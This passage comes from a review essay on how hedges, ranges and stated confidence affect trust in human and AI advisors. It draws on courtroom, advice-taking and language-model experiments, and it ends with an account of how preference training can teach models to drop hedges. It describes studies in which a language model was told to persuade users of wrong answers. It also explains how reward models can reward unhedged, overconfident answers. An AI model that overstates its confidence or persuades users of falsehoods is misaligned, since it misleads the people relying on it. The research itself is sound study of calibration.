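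The contrast between ranges and unquantified statements held up in a much larger test during the COVID-19 pandemic. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Giving a wide range, from 10% to 34%, may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the people who produced it. Saying only that the figure was uncertain lowered trust in both. In a further study of 2,309 people in the United Kingdom, ranges again did little harm to trust, whether the figures described current or projected deaths.

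Averages like these can hide disagreement, so an advisor who must convince one particular person can't rely on them. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes earlier studies of environmental health risks in which between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Kerr and colleagues also cite a study in which giving a range for future COVID-19 deaths reduced people's general trust in scientists.

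Research by Jon Krosnick and others on climate predictions, reported by Stanford News (2019), found that scientists may gain credibility by giving a likely range of outcomes. The gain may disappear if they add that nobody can quantify the full consequences. This is a problem for honest advisors, because the added statement may be true and important to the decision.

### How the hedges compare

The table gives the main results for five kinds of hedge. Researchers have tested ranges with human advisors, statistical models and official sources. The evidence on "I am not sure" and on numerical probabilities comes from human advisors, so it may not apply to machines. Researchers have studied stated reasons for doubt the least. The nearest example is a caveat that an estimate of the United Kingdom's economic output was likely to change as new information arrived. Blank cells mark effects that none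 of these experiments reported separately.

| Hedge | Effect on trust | Effect on advice-following |
|---|---|---|
| Admission of ignorance ("I am not sure"; "it could be higher or lower") | Much lower ratings for human advisors (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018); lower trust in official numbers and sometimes in their source (van der Bles and colleagues; Kerr and colleagues) | |
| Vague adverb or similar phrase ("probably", "more likely", "around") | Lower ratings for "probably" but not for "more likely" (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018); no effect of "around" on trust in official numbers or their source (Kerr and colleagues, citing earlier work) | |
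| Numerical probability ("a 57% chance") | Higher ratings than a flat prediction; equal ratings for "I am 57% confident" (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) | People followed it as often as certain advice, mostly when picking winners (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) |
| Range ("between 30 and 60 points") | Little or no loss of trust in official numbers, and none in their source (van der Bles and colleagues; Kerr and colleagues); less credible than an exact answer when the answer seems knowable (Rude and colleagues) | Usually a small gain: about 3 percentage points in sport and 6 in guessing survey answers; 0.02 to 0.04 in weight of advice (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) |
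| Stated reason for doubt ("likely to be revised as updated information becomes available") | No effect on trust in the source, in one experiment (Kerr and colleagues, citing earlier work) | |

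## What happens to trust when a confident advisor turns out to be wrong?

Most people in the experiments on hedges judged advice before they could know whether it was right. A client who deals with the same advisor for years will see some of the advice turn out to be wrong. According to the calibration hypothesis, people who can see how accurate an advisor has been reward justified confidence and punish unjustified confidence. If this is correct, an advisor who overstates her confidence gains influence only until people see the results.

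### One mistake by a confident witness

Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested this idea with courtroom testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes their two experiments. In one, 48 students read one of four versions of a transcript from a trial over a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure of the testimony or admitted being uncertain. In half of the versions, the witness made a mistake, claiming that the thief left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

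Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when the witness made no mistake, but less credible when the witness made a mistake. A prosecution witness who made a mistake but admitted being uncertain was as likely to bring about a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made no mistake. However, only about 12 students read each version, too few to show that the two witnesses were equally persuasive.

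In the other experiment, 103 participants read conflicting testimony from two witnesses to a car accident. At first, they found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the uncertain one more credible. These mistakes had nothing to do with the accident, so participants apparently took them as evidence of how reliable each witness's confidence was.

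This is a reasonable inference. If a witness's confidence is justified, she should be wrong about one time in twenty when she says she is 95% sure, and two times in five when she says she is 60% sure. A single error is therefore much more surprising from a witness who claims to be 95% sure, and it gives listeners more reason to doubt everything else she is sure about.

Tenney and colleagues think that people assume an advisor's confidence is justified until they see evidence against it. The calibration hypothesis therefore predicts, as the confidence heuristic does, that among advisors with no known record, the more confident one will be more persuasive. Their predictions differ only once people can compare what an advisor claimed with what happened.

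### Mistakes with a good excuse

A confident advisor can be wrong through no fault of her own. In two further experiments in 2008, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney again asked participants to choose between opposing witnesses to a car accident. They concluded that a witness's credibility depends on whether she was justified in believing what she said. A confident witness who lost credibility through a mistake regained it when the mistake turned out to be justified.

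*Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) gives the example of an eyewitness who confidently identifies a passenger in a car. In one version, he picks the wrong person, but only because the passenger has an identical twin. In another, he picks the right person, but camera footage shows that the passenger had his back turned the whole time, so the witness was guessing. In two experiments, strong evidence restored people's trust in a confident speaker who had been wrong, and weak evidence damaged their trust in a confident speaker who had been right.

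The second result is a problem for the AI system if it tells the chief engineer "certainly". Even if breakdowns fall, she may trust the system less if she later reads the analysis and finds that it supported only 80% confidence.

### Confidence as a commitment

According to *Speaker trustworthiness*, Vullioud and colleagues (2017) explain the penalty for confident errors by treating confidence as a commitment. They argue that a speaker who expresses confidence invites others to trust her and puts her reputation at risk if she is wrong. Listeners have reason to believe her because she would be unwise to take that risk without good evidence. A guarantee on a washing machine reassures buyers in a similar way, because the manufacturer has to pay if the machine breaks.

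Vullioud and colleagues found that confident speakers lost more trust than unconfident ones when they turned out to be wrong. They also lost more than speakers whom listeners had trusted for other reasons, such as a good record. This supports the idea that expressing confidence is a commitment, because if people were only annoyed at having believed something false, it should not matter why they had believed it.

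Tenney and colleagues (2019) found that people hold a speaker less responsible for confidence she conveys through tone, posture or gesture than through words, because nonverbal cues are vaguer. If a salesman says "I am certain that this roof will last twenty years," the customer can quote him when it leaks, but if he only nods and speaks firmly, he can deny that he promised anything. An advisor who wants to seem surer than she is therefore risks less by using her manner than by using words. An honest advisor who says "80%" in a firm voice commits herself only to the 80%.

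Tenney concluded in her doctoral dissertation that the common advice to always appear confident is sound only when the people judging you believe your confidence is warranted.

Governments can face the same penalty. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Batteux and colleagues had people in the United Kingdom read either a certain announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine or one that acknowledged what officials did not know. After participants read information that contradicted the announcement, trust and willingness to be vaccinated fell further among those who had read the certain version. Officials who exaggerate to encourage vaccination may therefore discourage it once people learn of the exaggeration.

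### When people can see the results

In witness studies, people judge someone in a story. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) instead had people use an advisor's help and rewarded them for accuracy. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten people from head-and-shoulders photographs. They could revise each estimate after receiving advice such as "Your advisor is 65% confident that the person's weight is between 90–99 lbs". Better estimates earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

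The researchers told participants that the advisors, who were fictional, had seen full-body pictures. Each participant had one advisor throughout. Half of the advisors averaged about 95% confidence and the other half about 30%. For the first five photographs, the advisor was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants learned the true weight after each one. For the last five, every advisor gave correct advice without stating confidence, and participants no longer learned the true weight.

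Afterwards, participants rated their advisor on qualities such as competence, reliability and trustworthiness. The average credibility ratings, on a five-point scale, fit the calibration hypothesis:

| | Always right at first | Always wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Confident advisor | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| Unconfident advisor | 3.67 | 2.84 |

Confidence lowered the inaccurate advisor's ratings almost twice as much as it raised the accurate advisor's, so an advisor who expected to be wrong as often as right would have earned better ratings by sounding unsure.

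Participants also forgave underconfidence. An advisor who says "30%" should be right about three times in ten, and would be right five times in a row only about once in 400 attempts. The unconfident advisor who was always right had therefore badly understated what he knew, yet his rating was only a third of a point below the confident advisor's. In a second study with similar feedback, the ratings were 4.27 and 4.41, and the difference was not statistically significant. When people can see that an advisor is right, too much caution seems to do him little harm.

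People who rated their advisor higher also tended to follow the advice more on the last five photographs. The weight of advice was 0.84 for advisors who had been right and 0.54 for those who had been wrong. The advisor's confidence made no reliable difference to this weight, although people rated advisors who had been confidently wrong lower than those who had been hesitantly wrong.

The figure of 0.54 looks high for an advisor who had just been wrong five times in a row. This may be partly because Sah and colleagues measured how far people moved but ignored the direction, so someone who moved away from advice she distrusted also scored above 0.

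### When checking costs money

In their second study, Sah and colleagues varied how easily people could find out whether the advisor was right. Each of the 377 participants saw five photographs. Some learned after every photograph how accurate the advisor had been, some never learned, and some could buy this information for one lottery ticket per photograph. Those who could buy it had to decide before seeing each photograph. Participants could earn at most two tickets per photograph.

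| Information about accuracy | Weight of advice, confident advisor | Weight of advice, unconfident advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When participants had no information about accuracy, they followed the confident advisor almost completely, whether he was right or wrong. They gave his advice a weight of 0.93, compared with 0.60 for the unconfident advisor. But they rated him only slightly more credible, at 3.54 compared with 3.20. When they could see that a confident advisor was right, they rated him much higher, at 4.41, but gave his advice no more weight. They seem to have had doubts about a confident advisor when they didn't know how accurate he was, but followed his advice anyway.

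When the information was for sale, confidence also discouraged people from checking. Of those with a confident advisor, 35% bought it at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. The first group bought it an average of 0.6 times out of five, and the second 1.6 times. Whether the advisor was right made no difference to how often people checked.

Declining to buy was often sensible, because a ticket cost half the most anyone could earn on a photograph. It is also sensible to check a confident advisor less often if his confidence is usually justified. But this means overconfidence makes an advisor's errors less likely to be noticed. In the pump case, the word "certainly" might lead the chief engineer to skip the review that would have revealed that the analysis left out the older pumps.

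Among people who bought no information, the weight of advice was 0.83 for a confident advisor and 0.42 for an unconfident one. Among those who bought some, it was 0.67 and 0.68. This suggests that checking removed the effect of confidence, but people chose whether to check, and those who did may already have been more careful.

Sah and colleagues suggest that ratings reflect what people consciously think of an advisor, while changes to people's own estimates may also reflect influences they don't notice. *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022) offers a simpler explanation for the results with free feedback. Each advisor was always right or always wrong, so participants who had learned which kind they had could gain nothing by also considering the advisor's confidence.

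### Smaller exaggerations

The overconfident financial advisor in Price and Stone's study stated confidence only about 15 points higher than his calibrated rival's, which made him harder to catch than an advisor who says "95%" and is then wrong five times in a row. Sah and colleagues suggest that students may have continued to prefer him because the exaggeration was too small to notice.

Stanciu and Fiser tested whether people can correct for an exaggeration of that size. They had 60 participants watch two fictional players guess which of two pictures showed a particular kind of alien. Over 120 rounds, participants saw each player's guess, how sure the player was, and the right answer. Every 30 rounds, they also saw each player's number of correct answers and average confidence. The participants then placed 60 bets without seeing the pictures, each time choosing between the two players' guesses,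 which always disagreed.

Some participants saw a calibrated player and an overconfident one who were right equally often. They should have taken about 15 points off the overconfident player's stated confidence before comparing the two. On average, they took off almost nothing, although individuals varied widely. 60% preferred the overconfident player as a future partner, which was not reliably different from an even split.

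Other participants saw a calibrated player and an underconfident one. They should have added about 15 points to the underconfident player's confidence, but they slightly favoured the calibrated player even when he was a little less sure. When choosing a future partner, 77% picked the calibrated player, although the underconfident player was right just as often. Understating confidence may therefore do little harm only to an advisor who is obviously right, like the one in Sah and colleagues' experiments.

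In a separate test with two equally confident players, 90% of participants preferred the more accurate one, so they had learned from watching who was right more often. But they did not use the gap between a player's confidence and accuracy to correct what that player said. Neither player had a reason to mislead them, though, and people might correct more when dealing with a salesman.

These results suggest that moderate exaggeration can go unnoticed even when an advisor has a long, public record. If the chief engineer hears "certainly" from a system that is right 80% of the time, she would have to count its failures and compare them with what it had claimed to notice the exaggeration.

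### Judging an advisor without knowing the answers

People can sometimes judge an advisor's reliability from their own knowledge. If a new colleague insists that the office is on the third floor, and you are sure it is on the fourth, you can tell that he is unreliable without asking anyone else. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people judge an advisor by how often the advisor agrees with them, and give more weight to cases where they are sure of their own view.

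They tested this by asking 46 participants which of two boxes contained more dots. Each participant received advice from four virtual advisors over 500 trials. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one was always right when he said "I'm sure", while the other said it just as often but regardless of whether he was right. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no such feedback.

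Accurate and calibrated advisors had more influence in both groups. They were also rated as more competent in both, but these effects narrowly missed statistical significance in the group without feedback. So people can partly detect unjustified confidence without seeing results, at least in a simple task that they get right about 70% of the time themselves.

Agreement with an advisor is weak evidence that the advisor is accurate. If a person is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and an advisor is independently right on 80%, they will both be right on 56% and both wrong on 6%, so they will agree on 62%. If the advisor is right on only 60%, they will agree on 54%. A 20-point difference in the advisor's accuracy therefore changes the rate of agreement by only eight points.

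Agreement is also misleading when people share the same mistakes. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung separately varied how often advisors were right and how often they agreed with the participant. Participants without feedback rated advisors who agreed with them more often as more competent, but did not reliably rate more accurate advisors higher. Accuracy still somewhat affected how far they followed the advice, but agreement affected it more.

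If the chief engineer judges the AI system by whether it agrees with her, she will trust it much less when it correctly contradicts one of her firmest beliefs, even though those are the cases where she has the most to learn from it.

### AI assistants that keep being wrong

AI assistants can be wrong repeatedly without users noticing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an advisor. In most of the experiments, the advisor was a language model told to argue as persuasively as possible for a given answer. The first four conversations established a good or bad track record for the advisor, and the fifth tested how much it could still influence people.

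In the clearest test, researchers randomly assigned 420 students to see or not see the correct answer after each question. The fifth question was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often students who had talked with the assistant accepted that answer.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Students saw correct answers | Students did not see them |
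|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers trusted the assistant with the good record much more. Among students who did not see them, 48% gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of on the advice of an assistant that had been wrong all four times before, while 38% followed the assistant with the good record. That difference was not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that they preferred the bad assistant.

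The 67% is also a reason for caution. Feedback had taught those students to trust a reliable assistant, and they then followed its wrong advice more often than students who knew nothing about its record. A good record justifies trusting an advisor more, but it also increases the harm she can do by overstating her next claim.

In an earlier experiment with 123 students who saw the correct answers, Jones and colleagues asked a fifth question that the students were unsure about. 61% accepted the answer of an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row, compared with 95% for one that had always been right. In a version where students didn't see the correct answers, each assistant persuaded about nine in ten. Trust seems to start high and fall when people see errors, which is evidence against the idea that AI systems have to earn it.

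Students in the version without feedback said that the always-right assistant made fewer mistakes than the always-wrong one, but they followed both equally. This resembles the gap between ratings and behaviour in Sah and colleagues' experiments, and suggests that asking users whether they trust an AI system is a poor way to find out whether they rely on it.

Firm knowledge gave people some protection. Across all four experiments, people who were 50% confident in their answer were about as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of the truth. When they were 90% confident, the assistant was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. An expert like the chief engineer should therefore resist a false conclusion better than a novice, though the results with confident students show that this protection is limited.

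Jones and colleagues also compared AI and human advisors, showing participants the correct answer each time. On the last question, 90% accepted the answer of an AI advisor that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The human advisors often explained even correct answers badly, which may be why a good record did not help them more. An AI system may lose more trust than a person does when people can see how often it has been wrong.

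This study varied how accurate the assistants were, not how much confidence they expressed, so it can't show whether users would have forgiven an assistant that said "I am about 60% sure" before each mistake. Students rated it about equally likely that an unreliable assistant was mistaken or that it had instructions to mislead them. An AI system that exaggerates for a good cause could struggle to convince users afterwards that it had meant well.

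An earlier study did vary an AI system's confidence. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala and colleagues had people play a betting game with help from an AI system that stated how confident it was. A few confident errors damaged trust, which recovered very slowly, and people also did worse at the game. The study predates the assistants that Jones and colleagues tested, so it is better evidence that confident errors damage trust in AI than of how much they would damage it now.

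### Which overconfident advisors get caught?

Sah and colleagues expect overconfidence to backfire for weather forecasters and sports tipsters, because anyone can compare their predictions with what happened. They expect it to succeed more often for political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are often vague, come with many conditions and can't be checked for a long time. Jones and colleagues make a similar point about AI. People often ask AI systems about things they don't know, and may learn only years later whether advice about a career or an investment was good. Even then, the outcome depends on much besides the advice.

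The advice on pump maintenance falls somewhere in between. Breakdowns are easy to count, but the count also depends on luck. If the pumps usually break down about 50 times a year and the breakdowns are independent of one another, the number will typically vary by about seven from year to year. A count of 47 or 53 after the change would therefore not show whether the system was right. The chief engineer might need several years of records to find out, and by then the company may have replaced the pumps or the system.

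She will also see results only for the advice she accepts. If she hears "80%" and rejects the conclusion, she keeps servicing the pumps as before and never learns how many breakdowns the change would have prevented. She can learn from her records that a system persuaded her to make a bad decision, but not that she was wrong to ignore an honest one.

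## How do people respond to hedged and confident answers from AI systems?

The developers of a language model can influence how it words its answers in millions of conversations. If a phrase such as "I'm not sure" leads users to check wrong answers and accept right ones, developers should want their models to use it. If the phrase only makes users trust every answer less, people will reject some of the correct answers from an honest system that hedges, along with its errors. Several experiments have tested which of these happens.

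### Answers with no hedge

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) recorded how often people relied on an AI system's answer after different opening phrases. Nobody relied on answers that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These rates are all multiples of four percentage points, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. That is enough to rule out chance for the gap between 0% and 96%, but not for the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure".

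Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, repeated this kind of test with people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. They recruited 45 people for each pairing. Participants saw difficult geography questions, such as what the capital of Malawi is, and only the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "It is most likely". They then chose between using the reply and looking up the answer later.

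People relied on answers with emphatic openings, such as "I am confident that it is", about 65% of the time on average, and less often on hedged answers. They relied even more often on answers with plain openings, such as "The answer is", as earlier work had also found. This is probably because people who know a fact, such as the capital of Malawi, usually just state it, so saying that they are certain raises the possibility of doubt.

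Users therefore take an unhedged answer as a confident one. If the AI system tells the chief engineer that "servicing the pumps less often will reduce breakdowns", she is likely to think this nearly certain, even without a word like "certainly". If the system's credence is 80%, leaving out the hedge overstates its confidence. This matters in practice because, as Rathi and colleagues note, language models rarely express their confidence unless prompted.

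The same hedge can also mean different things in different languages. When Rathi and colleagues prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to include expressions of confidence, 59% of its expressions in Japanese were weak, far more than in English. But Japanese speakers relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Since the same people judged both languages, the difference probably comes from how they interpret the hedges. Where people routinely hedge to be polite, listeners have reason to discount the hedges. An AI system that hedged every answer might also teach its users to discount its hedges, though this experiment did not test that.

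The researchers also prompted models to answer exam questions in Mandarin, but left Mandarin out of the reliance test because the models produced too few weak hedges in it. They describe the overall results as overreliance, but whether people rely on a model too much depends partly on how accurate it is. GPT-4o's emphatic answers to the English exam questions were wrong 11% of the time, so relying on two thirds of them could be reasonable. Emphatic answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model tested, were wrong 38% of the time in English and 77% in German, so relying on them at the same rate would be a serious mistake.

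### Hedges that say nothing about accuracy

Participants in these tests saw only an opening phrase, but Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) showed people whole answers in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions, and everyone could look for information elsewhere.

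One group saw the search engine's answers without hedges. Two other groups saw hedges in half of the answers, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the search engine less often than people who saw no hedges. They also had less confidence in its answers and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggested that they did better because they accepted fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. This is some evidence that first-person hedges worked better, but the difference between the two kinds of hedge could be due to chance.

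Oba and Berger found that a first-person hedge makes a salesman's claim more persuasive than an impersonal hedge does. This looks like the opposite result, but a speaker who says "it seems to me" still endorses the claim, unlike one who says "I'm not sure."

Random hedges probably made people more accurate because the search engine was bad and the hedges led people to rely on it less. Suppose someone who looks up an answer herself is right 70% of the time, and the search engine is right 50% of the time. She will be right 50% of the time if she accepts all its answers, and 60% of the time if she looks up half of the questions herself. But if the search engine were right 90% of the time, looking up the same half would lower her score from 90% to 80%, unless she also took its answer into account. A hedge that lowers trust in general therefore helps only when users already trust a system too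 much.

Expressing moderate doubt may work better than expressing a lot or a little. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025), 156 people played the word-guessing game Codenames with simulated help from a language model. Trust, satisfaction and performance were higher when the model expressed medium uncertainty than when it expressed high or low uncertainty. This held whether or not the model's advice was accurate, so better advice does not explain the higher trust.

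### What models know and what readers think they know

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability, and its top option tends to be right more often when that probability is high. Users normally see only the words of the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information about accuracy reaches users.

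In one study, 301 people read answers from three language models and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models had given the right one a higher probability about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right one higher only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers were right therefore didn't reach readers. People also greatly overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions.

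Longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a second experiment, 179 of the participants read answers with long explanations, short explanations or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the version without an explanation gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. People were least confident in answers with no explanation and most confident in those with long ones. But they rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, which was not a reliable difference.

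Length therefore has much the same effect as a confident manner. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and a model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. To get its conclusion accepted, an AI system could add a hundred words of explanation instead of exaggerating its confidence, and readers who can't follow the explanation would still be more likely to believe the conclusion.

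In the same experiment, hedges strongly affected people's confidence in an answer. Confidence was lowest when the answer began "I am not sure", higher when it began "I am somewhat sure", and highest when it began "I am sure". In the longer versions, the hedge may not be the only cause, because telling a model to sound unsure sometimes made its reasoning worse. For example, in an explanation about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 wrote that they might move off in different directions.

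Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the hedges matched the models' own probabilities. They kept only the ratings of answers whose hedges already matched, such as an "I am not sure" answer to which the model had given a low probability. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, no participant used a model whose hedges were consistently reliable, and people who did might learn to pay more attention to them.

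Participants also chose their own answers to the exam questions, however, and knowing which of the model's answers to doubt did not make these more accurate when the hedges matched the models' probabilities. Across all the questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Doubting an answer is useful only to someone who has a better source. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment could look for one, and the chief engineer can examine the breakdown records.

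### Hedges on the wrong answers

Hedges benefit a user most when they lower acceptance of wrong answers without lowering acceptance of right ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested how much this depends on which answers are hedged.

The researchers used a puzzle in which a person and an AI system build a pattern together. Only the person can see the pattern, and only the system can see the 24 similar pieces. If the person asks for "the pink spiral piece" and there are two of them, the system may place the wrong one without either partner noticing. The researchers call this uncertainty about which object a description refers to "referential uncertainty".

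In the experiment, 210 people read recorded exchanges from this puzzle and took the place of the person giving instructions. For each piece that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had placed, they chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The exchanges were difficult, and only about 36% of the placements were correct.

Each participant saw one of five versions. The first group saw GPT-4.1's original messages, which were often vague or just repeated the instruction. The second saw the same messages with a precise description of the chosen piece. The third and fourth groups saw the description and, on some placements, a hedge. For the third group, the researchers used the right answers to hedge about half of the wrong placements and none of the correct ones. For the fourth, hedges appeared wherever GPT-4.1's own estimate showed high uncertainty. The fifth group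 saw the original messages and the board itself.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements | How confident the AI seemed (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 85.5 |
| Description added | 79% | 57% | 85.7 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong placements | 74% | 36% | 58.5 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own estimate | 60% | 50% | 56.6 |
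| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% | 83.3 |

With the original messages, people could not tell right placements from wrong ones at all. Adding a description produced half the total fall in acceptance of wrong placements, from 78% to 57%, although the system seemed just as confident. People could compare the description with what they had asked for, so they did not have to judge the system by how sure it sounded.

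Well-placed hedges reduced acceptance of the wrong placements that carried them to 34%, from 59% when people saw only the description. That drop was statistically significant, but the drop in acceptance of correct placements, from 79% to 74%, could easily be due to chance. With these hedges, people distinguished right from wrong placements about as well as those who could see the board.

No real system can hedge this way, because that would require identifying which of its answers were wrong. The hedges based on GPT-4.1's own estimate are a more realistic test. The researchers separately asked the model how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when it spread its probability across many pieces. They ended up hedging 29 wrong placements and 13 correct ones.

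On those 13 correct placements, acceptance was 49%, compared with 87% when people saw only the description. Poelitz and colleagues report no significance test for this difference. On the 29 wrong placements, acceptance was 41%, compared with 57% with the description alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across all correct placements, acceptance was 18 points lower than with the description alone, which was also not significant.

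Poelitz and colleagues conclude that a system's hedges can do more harm than good when they rest on a poor estimate. In their study, the gap between acceptance of correct and wrong placements was significantly smaller, by 27 points, with these hedges than with perfectly placed ones. But the study does not show that these hedges did worse than no hedges.

It was also a very weak estimate. About 69% of the hedges were on wrong placements, but about 64% of all placements were wrong, so random hedges would have done nearly as well. A better estimate should give results somewhere between the two hedged groups. How far hedges can be trusted depends on the model. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the models tested, including GPT-5, expressed confidence in words unreliably by default.

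A sample of 100 placements, of which 36 are correct, shows the difference between the two kinds of hedging more clearly. At the rates in the table, people who see only the description accept about 28 correct placements and 37 wrong ones. With perfectly placed hedges, they would accept about 13 fewer wrong placements and 2 fewer correct ones. With hedges based on the model's estimate, they would accept about 4 fewer wrong placements and 7 fewer correct ones. Both kinds make people more cautious overall, so a researcher who measured only average trust might think that both had worked.

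Asking users for their impressions would not reveal the problem, because they found the interaction smoother when they could not tell right answers from wrong ones. On a five-point scale, people who saw the original messages rated its smoothness 4.1 on average, while those who saw the perfectly placed hedges rated it 3.3.

### How much the age of the models matters

The models in these experiments are old by the standards of the field. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, PaLM 2 from 2023, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 from 2024, and GPT-4.1 from April 2025. Kim and colleagues used a fictional search engine, but they ran their experiment when far fewer people had used such tools.

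A model's age probably matters little for how people react to "I'm not sure", because the researchers controlled which phrases participants saw. It matters more for whether that reaction helps users. General caution helped users of a search engine that was wrong half the time, but it would often mislead users of a system that was nearly always right. Newer models may also be better at hedging on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. People's expectations may have changed too. A user who has seen hundreds of correct answers might pay less attention to a hedge, or more if hedges have become rare.

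### Claims that are true but hard to believe

None of these experiments tested the chief engineer's situation, in which a hedged claim is true but the listener has good reason to doubt it. The researchers chose questions that participants could not answer alone, such as ones about obscure capitals or from specialist exams. Jones and colleagues had assistants argue for the correct answer to people who were confident of a different one, but did not vary how sure the assistants sounded.

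The experiments do point to a difficulty for an honest system in that position. When a well-calibrated system says it is 80% sure, most of the claims it hedges are true. Suppose it makes 100 such claims and its users react as people did when GPT-4.1 hedged on the basis of its own estimate. The hedges would stop users from accepting about 30 of the 80 true claims and about 3 of the 20 false ones. These numbers are only an illustration, because they rest on the 13 correct placements and 29 wrong ones. But they show how users could fail to accept many true conclusions from a perfectly calibrated system if they take every hedge as a warning that the answer is probably wrong.

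A hedge that conveys 80% confidence should cause less of this than one that conveys only doubt. To someone who initially thinks an answer is 10% likely to be right, "80%" is a strong endorsement, while "I'm not sure" might seem to confirm her scepticism. The experiments with language models described here used verbal hedges, so they don't show how users would react to a numerical one.

In earlier studies, other AI systems did display numerical confidence, with mixed results. Kim and colleagues describe one in which this helped people classify the sentiment of texts and answer questions. Poelitz and colleagues describe another in which people accepted confident recommendations more often than unconfident ones but made no better decisions, because the cases that were hard for the system were also hard for them. The chief engineer has information about the pumps that the AI system may lack,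 so she is better placed than those users to benefit from an honest number.

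## Why do language models learn to drop hedges, and can training restore them?

Human advisors may exaggerate to win clients from their rivals, whereas developers train a language model to produce answers that score well. If answers without hedges score better, training will gradually remove the hedges, whether or not the developers intended this.

### How preference training can remove hedges

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a common form of this training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives an answer to a question a numerical score, called the reward. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

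The reward model turns the difference between two rewards into a prediction of which answer people will pick:

probability of picking A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Suppose two answers differ only in that B contains a hedge, and raters pick A 60% of the time. Equal scores would predict an even split, so the reward model has to score A about 0.4 higher to predict this correctly. The language model then receives an extra 0.4 every time it leaves out the hedge, so it can learn to leave it out almost always, even though raters preferred that only 60% of the time. Developers often penalize the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which limits the effect but doesn't reverse it.

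If the unhedged answers the raters saw were more often correct, they had good reason to pick them. But the reward model can learn to reward the absence of a hedge in itself, and it will then do so for wrong answers too.

### Reward models that penalize hedges

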